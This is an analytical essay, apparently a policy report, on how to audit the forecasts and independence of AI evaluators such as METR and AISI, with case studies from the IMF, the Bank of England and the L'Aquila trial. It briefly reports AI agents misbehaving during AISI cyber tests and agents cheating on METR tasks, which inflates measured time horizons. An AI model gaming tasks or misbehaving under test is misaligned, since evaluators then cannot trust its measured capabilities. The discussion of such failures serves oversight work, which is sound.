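The observed rate is a poor guide to what agents will do elsewhere. The behaviour occurred in about 8% of runs overall, but in roughly a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

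It is also unclear whether the judgement was right for earlier models. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring not designed to watch agents, so similar behaviour could have gone unnoticed before. AISI is now checking its past evaluations, and the results will help an auditor tell whether the judgement was sound for earlier models or had held only by luck.

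### A dated bound from 2025

METR made a prediction that is much easier to score in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report used METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

METR then calculated an upper bound on the time horizon OpenAI's models might reach by April 2026. It resampled its data many times, estimating the current time horizon and growth rate from each sample. It projected each result forward, with a 60-day head start in case OpenAI already had similar models in private use. The upper bound was the 97.5th percentile of these projections, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating the trend would put the bound below 20 hours, which was still less than it considered necessary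 for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

The bound held for the OpenAI models that METR measured. Smith of the news site gentic.news reported preliminary results in which GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's standard scoring. That is also close to what the trend implied. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, the time horizon would reach about 4.4 hours in five months if it doubled every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, and 6.4 hours if it doubled every four, METR's estimate for recent years. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, later put recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would give roughly 7 hours.

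One success is weak evidence that the method works, because a bound set this high should almost always hold. METR also did not measure everything the bound covered. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it gives no figure, and warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

The bound applied only to OpenAI. A reader who took it as a limit for the whole industry would have been alarmed in February, when METR first estimated 14 hours 30 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. An auditor who judged an industry-wide version of the forecast in February would have reached the opposite result from one who waited until April.

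The test also changed after METR made the forecast, because METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. By February METR considered even this set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

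Cheating now makes such a forecast even harder to settle. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting successful cheating as success raised the time horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Whether a new bound of 20 hours proved correct would depend on how cheating was scored, so the settlement rule would have to specify that as well as the set of tasks.

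### Forecasts with conditions attached

In its November report, METR also made two predictions about the next six months without giving probabilities. It thought "on-trend" agents were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and unlikely to be able to acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. In May, METR ruled out highly robust rogue deployments in early 2026, which is consistent with the second prediction.

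METR had based the first prediction partly on its own earlier study, in which AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no benefit. That support weakened in February 2026, when METR reported that newer models did seem to speed programmers up materially, though it no longer trusted the study's method, partly because some programmers declined to work without AI. The prediction probably still held, because a material gain can be far short of tenfold.

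The "on-trend" condition is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any error. If an agent had made researchers ten times as fast, METR could have said it was ahead of the trend. The numerical bound partly solves this problem, because an auditor can treat agents above 13 hours 25 minutes as off-trend and void the prediction for them.

A month before, METR had attached a different condition to a verdict on Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and believed the same of other models within the scope of Anthropic's report. The verdict has no end date, so it stops applying only when somebody decides that a new model is too different, which is the kind of decision that AISI made too late.

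METR's reviews also show why an auditor should grade a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

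METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It changed its mind because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. It is legitimate to use this evidence to judge whether Anthropic was right, but Anthropic had neither piece when it released the model. A score based only on outcomes would give Anthropic full credit, even though the later evidence cannot show that the decision was well founded at the time.

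### How well outsiders forecast AI progress

METR's correct bound would be more impressive if outsiders had found AI progress hard to predict. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and they tended to expect rapid progress. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models.

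| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
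| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on every question except the one about public opinion. On the benchmarks, respondents who gave 80% ranges were well calibrated, since about 81% of their ranges contained the outcome. But hundreds of ranges were scored against only five results, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

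The forecasters did worse on questions about risk. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating was 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous models. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to establish much. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts make biological and other such weapons. They also underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points, so AISI was not alone in being surprised by models' cybersecurity skills.

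Outsiders with public data can therefore forecast benchmark results fairly well, and METR's success with a cautious upper bound is not evidence of unusual skill. Evaluators have seen unreleased models and confidential records, which ought to help them most with questions about real harm and the reliability of safeguards, but METR and AISI gave no probabilities on those subjects. If both organisations answered the same questions as the survey's forecasters, by the same deadline, an auditor could measure how much their access improves their predictions.

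## Who does the audit, and how independent it is

Auditing a track record requires judgement calls. METR's own staff, for instance, might grade METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring more leniently than a rival would.

"Independent" is a vague description of an auditor, so it helps to ask who appoints the auditor, who pays, who chooses the cases, who grants access to the evidence, who can block or redact the results, and what personal ties the auditor has to the people under review. An auditor can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic but needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's internal data.

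A developer that controls which reviews are published can distort the record even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of approving a borderline risk report. A developer that hires all three and publishes only a favourable review has a 7 in 8 chance of getting one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from looking for a lenient auditor. It also proposes that auditors disclose financial relationships, and that anyone who moves between auditing and the industry, in either direction, first observe a waiting period.

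### Grading one's own forecasts

Grading their own forecasts takes forecasters little time or effort, because they know what they meant and usually have the evidence already, but it also lets them decide the doubtful cases.

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. In 2024 Benaich's team gave themselves five out of ten. They counted as correct a prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's list of the year's top hits, citing evidence that included a song that had reached number 27 in Germany. They also counted a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models, partly because OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money to make chips. A strict outsider could mark both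 wrong and reduce the score to three. To the team's credit, they print each prediction beside the evidence, so anyone can regrade it.

The choice of grading rule can matter as much as how lenient the grader is. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. They found that the quantities they had forecast were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule.

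An outsider who asked only whether each event had happened on time would grade more harshly. In the scenario, agents scored 85% on SWE-Bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. Real agents had reached neither score by then. By the end of the year they had passed 65% on OSWorld but had not reached 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, so a grader who ignored the deadline would mark one prediction right and one wrong. All of these rules are reasonable, so forecasters should choose one before they know the results.

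### A permanent office, a hired reviewer and a public inquiry

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001, and the office has reviewed the IMF's forecasts. It answers to the Executive Board, which represents the member countries, not to the managers whose work it reviews. The Board appoints the office's director for a single six-year term and bars them from joining the IMF's staff afterwards, so the director has little to gain from pleasing management.

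Because the office is permanent, it can examine forecasts made over many years. In 2014 it found that the IMF's forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, but tended to be too optimistic for countries to which the IMF had made exceptionally large loans.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office depends on the records that IMF staff keep. Its 2016 review of the IMF's part in the Greek, Irish and Portuguese debt crises reported that staff had prepared many documents outside the usual channels and that the office could not find some of the records on sensitive matters. In some cases it could not establish who had made a decision. The IMF's Executive Board supervises the office, which is awkward because the Board also approved the loans under review.

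The Bank of England instead commissioned a one-off review. In 2023, after inflation had risen far above the Bank's forecasts, its governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that the forecasts had become much less accurate, but other central banks and forecasters had made similar errors. He also found serious faults in the Bank's software and main economic model, and made twelve recommendations.

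Bernanke had the expertise and stature to criticise the Bank, and his career did not depend on it. But the Bank set his terms of reference, and its own evaluation unit supported his team. After he left, the Bank could decide which recommendations to adopt. He made no recommendation on one of the most contentious questions, whether the Bank's rate-setters should publish their own forecasts of interest rates.

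A statutory inquiry has much stronger powers. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can compel people to testify and hand over documents. In 2023 the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the Covid-19 Inquiry unredacted WhatsApp messages, and lost. But ministers set up these inquiries. Boris Johnson appointed Hallett to chair the Covid-19 Inquiry while he was Prime Minister, even though it would examine his own decisions. Inquiries are also slow. Hallett's second report came out more than five years after the first lockdown.

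| | Self-grading | IMF evaluation office | Bernanke review | UK statutory inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer | The forecaster | The Executive Board | The Bank's governing board | A minister |
| Who pays | The forecaster | The IMF, on a budget the Board approves | The Bank | The government |
| Who chooses the cases | The forecaster | The office's director | The Bank, through the terms of reference | The minister sets the terms; the chair chooses within them |
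| Access to evidence | Complete | Broad, but dependent on staff records | Whatever the Bank provides | The chair can compel it |
| Who can withhold findings | The forecaster | The Board | The Bank | The minister or the chair, on limited grounds |
| Main weakness | Leniency in doubtful cases | The Board helped make the decisions | No power after the report | Slow, and set up by the government under review |

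A permanent office is best suited to scoring an AI institute's predictions, because outcomes become known over several years and someone has to keep the log in the meantime. An inquiry makes more sense after a disaster, when people may have reasons to hide what they knew.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about an AI evaluator's independence concerns METR's work at Anthropic, where the terms changed during 2026.

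On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines what Anthropic's August report said about misaligned models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. They based the review entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

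An unused veto still matters to an auditor, because outsiders might never hear of another review that the company had vetoed. The evaluator's published record would then look more favourable to the company than its full record. An evaluator that accepts a veto should therefore publish how many reviews it starts and how many it finishes.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, and that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

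*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the new terms. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

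### The redacted assessment

On 5 November METR published its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

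METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

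When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Outsiders can compare the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic with public benchmark scores, but they cannot properly check METR's explanation of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential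 information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. A year earlier, METR had judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. This time it wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

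Anthropic also influenced what METR could examine. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A company that cannot veto a report can still prevent a finding this way, so an auditor should ask for the original plan and a list of everything the company removed from it.

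People are already drawing important conclusions from the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

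The chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity may be a reason not to publish the material, but does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This is a good answer to the reason Anthropic gave. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that companies publish redacted reports but give the full versions to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

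But Members of Parliament might struggle to interpret the technical evidence, and every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. A second evaluator could instead examine the unredacted report at Anthropic's offices and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text for a future auditor to check.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

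In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) calls the comparison badly misleading. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

Gyges also objects to METR's personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts no cash from AI developers, but it accepts free use of their models.

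METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, paid for the programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to go to METR, but admits having no proof. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Some of these concerns have partial answers. During the November assessment, METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly for data analysis. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In August, METR's *Updates* announced that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That should make it less dependent on any one funder, unless most of the money comes from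 people with a stake in AI companies.

METR has also published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May it found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. It has kept that review available beside an updated one, so readers can see its verdict on the report as Anthropic first supplied it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

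These reviews show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but not that it does so as often as it should. METR's clearest failed reassurance was about OpenAI, so it isn't evidence that METR favors Anthropic. A better test would be to give METR and an evaluator with no such ties the same evidence about several companies, have each estimate the risks separately, and check whether METR's estimates are consistently lower for Anthropic.

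Gyges's point about access is harder to answer. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing this incentive not to criticise doesn't remove it, but a legal right of access would, at least for the evaluators who had that right.

### Models withheld from AISI

Government evaluators can lose access too. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic refused to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing. The refusal worried people in the British government, according to the Financial Times' unnamed sources.

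Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to Politico, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. METR, a private organisation, did test Opus 5.5 before its release.

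AISI's access therefore depends on American companies and, if the report is right, on the American government. An ally's security policy and a developer's wish for a good review are different kinds of pressure, but either can leave gaps in AISI's record. If developers withheld the models most likely to cause trouble, AISI could score very well on the models it tested without having assessed the dangerous ones.

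An auditor should therefore list every major model released during the period and, for each one AISI did not test, record who withheld it and why. It would be unfair to count an untested model as AISI's error, but a minister should know if the institute's score covers only 12 of the year's 20 releases.

### Who audits the evaluator?

Few organisations have the skills to judge an AI evaluator's technical work, and many of their staff know one another. METR has examined Anthropic and OpenAI. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

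AISI also planned to have METR review the July incident in its cyber tests. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates did not include this review, although METR publishes some of its investigations elsewhere. METR is well qualified, but two evaluators that expect to review each other's work have a reason to be lenient. They may also share assumptions that neither would think to question.

Much of a track-record audit doesn't need this rare expertise. A statistician can draw the sample and calculate the scores, and good settlement rules will decide most cases. The auditor needs experts when an outcome is ambiguous or when someone has to judge whether a test was sound. It can recruit them from universities and rival evaluators, have two of them grade each doubtful case separately, and, where possible, hide whose prediction they are grading. If the auditor publishes the grades, anyone can recalculate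 the scores.

Someone also has to check the auditor. The IMF's Executive Board commissioned outside reviews of the IMF's evaluation office in 2006, 2013 and 2018. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise accounting firms. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Contributors to the proposal include staff from METR and Apollo Research, which such a body might supervise, so governments should also seek advice from people outside the field.

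Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits of developers by how much confidence they can provide. They regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

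If a prediction log recorded these levels, a track-record auditor could score verdicts from each level separately. A verdict reached after eleven weeks inside a company should be more reliable than one from a short test of a finished model. If the extra access made no difference to accuracy, evaluators would have a reason to rethink how they use it.

Whether evaluators should need a licence is now in dispute in the US Congress. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there would not require one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

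A regulator that licensed evaluators could remove any that hid conflicts of interest or repeatedly gave bad advice. But with so few qualified evaluators, strict entry rules could protect the existing ones from competition, and a government could refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities. A regulator could admit new evaluators to the lowest tier based on their expertise and disclosed ties, then require a scored record before they handle the most serious risks.

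## How blame changes what advisers say

Evaluators whose records affect their funding or licences have a reason to consider how each statement might later count against them. They will warn on weaker evidence if they expect much more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, and will keep quiet about dangers they think are quite likely if they expect the reverse.

### The warning threshold

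Suppose an adviser thinks a harmful event has probability p and must either warn of it or say nothing. A miss would cost the adviser M in blame, and a false alarm would cost F. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it brings blame only if the event doesn't happen. Silence has an expected cost of pM. Warning is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

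An adviser who wants to minimize blame, and who would get nine times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, will warn at any probability above 10%. If that ratio is reversed, the adviser will warn only above 90%.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) write in *Judging political judgment* that, in practice, misses usually bring more blame than false alarms. They remark that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. A low threshold for warning may also be right for the public. If a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary warning, the adviser ought to warn once the probability of danger reaches 1%. Blame distorts advice when the ratio of blame for misses to blame for false alarms differs from the ratio of the harm they do.

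Changing the threshold doesn't make an adviser better at telling danger from safety. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and gives each a score. The scores of safe and dangerous models follow two overlapping bell curves, with the dangerous models scoring 1.5 standard deviations higher on average.

| Situation | Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
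|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both errors | 50% | 24 | 76 | 12 |
| Nine times as much blame for a miss | 10% | 77 | 23 | 204 |
| Same blame, better tests | 10% | 89 | 11 | 95 |

From the first row to the second, the institute catches three times as many dangerous models without learning anything new, but raises 17 times as many false alarms. In the last row, its tests separate the average scores by 2.5 standard deviations instead of 1.5, and misses and false alarms both become rarer. An auditor who counted only misses would see both changes as improvements.

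Advisers can avoid choosing a threshold by stating a probability and leaving the decision to their clients, as Tetlock and Mellers (2011) recommend in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. A politician who thinks a 1% chance of attack is intolerable could argue for acting at 1%, but should not press analysts to raise their estimate. Tetlock and Mellers concede that few politicians would want to say publicly how many missed attacks they would accept in return for fewer false alarms.

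Lehner and colleagues report that some intelligence analysts object that scoring would discourage early warnings, because policymakers need to hear about a danger before analysts are confident of it. But an early warning can carry a low probability, and a 10% forecast of an event that never happens adds only 0.01 to a Brier score before averaging.

### Accountability ping-pong

Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the available clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for seeing too many connections before the invasion of Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong", in which an agency lowers its threshold for warning after a miss, gets a reputation for false alarms, and then raises the threshold until it misses something again. Critics similarly accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the threat of influenza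 in 2009 and of reacting too slowly to Covid-19 in 2020.

There is only weak evidence that criticism over 11 September caused the error about Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers offer the cycle as a hypothesis, do not test it, and describe their graphs of the harm it does as speculative. The official commission on the attacks reported in July 2004, almost two years after the Iraq estimate, although Congress and the press had been criticising the agencies well before then. Foreign intelligence services that had not been responsible for preventing the attacks also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American analysts had another reason to fear missing a threat, because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agencies had thought.

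A proper test would compare the agencies' warnings on many subjects before and after September 2001. If blame had only lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, the agencies would have caught more real dangers and raised more false alarms, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

### The L'Aquila trial

On 31 March 2009, six scientists and a senior official met in L'Aquila, Italy, to discuss the small earthquakes that had shaken the area since October. An amateur seismologist had been alarming residents by predicting a larger earthquake. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes a phone call in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, said he was calling the meeting because "we want to reassure and calm people".

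The meeting lasted an hour. According to *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013), its minutes recorded that nobody can predict earthquakes with certainty, that the L'Aquila region had the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term. The public heard a simpler message from the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who had told a television station earlier that day that there was no danger and that people would do better to drink a glass of local wine than to worry. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

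The prosecutor accused the seven men of negligence, carelessness and malpractice in assessing the risk and informing the public, not of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 the trial judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He called their risk assessment "too approximate, generic and ineffective", partly because it had not considered the weakness of local buildings. He also found that false reassurance had changed how people behaved.

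According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link. In November 2014 the appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It ruled that their analysis was scientifically correct, that no regulation defined a proper risk assessment, and that only the Department of Civil Protection was responsible for what the public was told. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by the national geophysics institute (INGV).

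Imperiale and Vanclay think that the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian rules on risk assessment were inadequate, and that some of them had let the department use them in a political stunt. The ruling may also discourage scientists from speaking publicly, because it protects those who advise officials privately and let the officials address the public.

Many people expected the convictions to produce false alarms. Melandri, a defence lawyer, predicted in Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* that experts would "cry wolf when in doubt". Three months later, on 31 January 2013, tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany led a mayor to evacuate a town centre. Nearby councils advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, and no large earthquake followed.

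*Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (BBC News, 2013) reports that the new head of civil protection, Franco Gabrielli, blamed the alarm on the L'Aquila sentence. His spokeswoman said that scientists who thought a risk was between zero and 40% would now say 40%. Stefano Gresta, the president of the geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had made scientists more cautious about their role, but he also blamed poor communication between the scientists and local officials. The night's events had escalated from a single tweet by the council.

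One evacuation is not enough to show that the trial made officials more cautious. The memory of 309 deaths might have made a mayor cautious even without a trial, and Gabrielli's department had its own interest in criticising the verdict. A better study would compare evacuations after similar tremors in three periods: before the earthquake, between the earthquake and the verdict, and after the acquittals.

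### How advisory bodies avoid blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes three types of strategy for avoiding blame. One type, presentational strategies, relies on arguments, excuses and careful wording. Abbot Smith used one in 1969 when he answered a senator's list of intelligence failures by pointing out that his office had foreseen Sputnik. His defence was fair, so avoiding blame isn't always dishonest.

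Agency strategies move responsibility to somebody else. Bertolaso did this when he said eminent seismologists would speak at L'Aquila "instead of us". Gresta made a similar separation from the scientists' side in 2013, when he said their role must be limited to their results and interpretations.

Policy strategies are ways of working that leave advisers with less to be blamed for. One example is the British pandemic modellers' use of deliberately extreme worst cases. Advisers are safer still if they refuse to advise at all. Claims Journal's *Italy Disaster Experts Quit Over Quake Trial* (2012) reports that members of Italy's disaster commission resigned after the 2012 verdict. They may have resigned as much in protest as to protect themselves, but the government lost their advice either way.

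### Judging advisers on their methods or their results

Advisers can be held accountable for how they reached a conclusion (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability). Psychologists have generally preferred process accountability. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose which of a company's products to support, told them their choice had done badly, and gave them more money to divide between the products. Students who expected to be judged on results put more into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on their reasoning.

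Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the research found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most self-critical when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to well-informed listeners whose views they don't know and who care about accuracy and sound reasoning. People who know the listeners' views tend to move towards them, and people who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it. An official inquiry after a disaster meets few of the conditions that encourage self-criticism.

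Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer one, run during a forecasting tournament. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers gave everyone the same training and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability.

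The outcome group received Brier scores. The process group received scores for their methods. Half of these scores were based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from trained forecasters who rated the group's written explanations. A hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts. When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the outcome group scored 0.28 on the doubled Brier scale, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the season. The difference among individuals was small and appeared only on later questions.

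The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its explanations persuaded readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy, whichever group had written the explanation.

Chang and colleagues also found that forecasters with no accountability did much worse, but that comparison is unreliable because those forecasters had no training or feedback, and the researchers had not randomly assigned them alongside the main groups. Unequal dropout may also have affected the main result. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. More importantly, nobody risked a job or a prison sentence, and the questions had clear answers within months.

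AI evaluators forecast common safeguard failures under conditions like those, so outcome scores should work well there. For rare disasters, where an evaluator may wait decades for feedback, judging the method is often the only option. But process accountability can become a formality. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that analysts may spend their effort persuading superiors that they have been rigorous. People can also game outcome scores. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if earnings rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth.

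### Protected reporting in aviation

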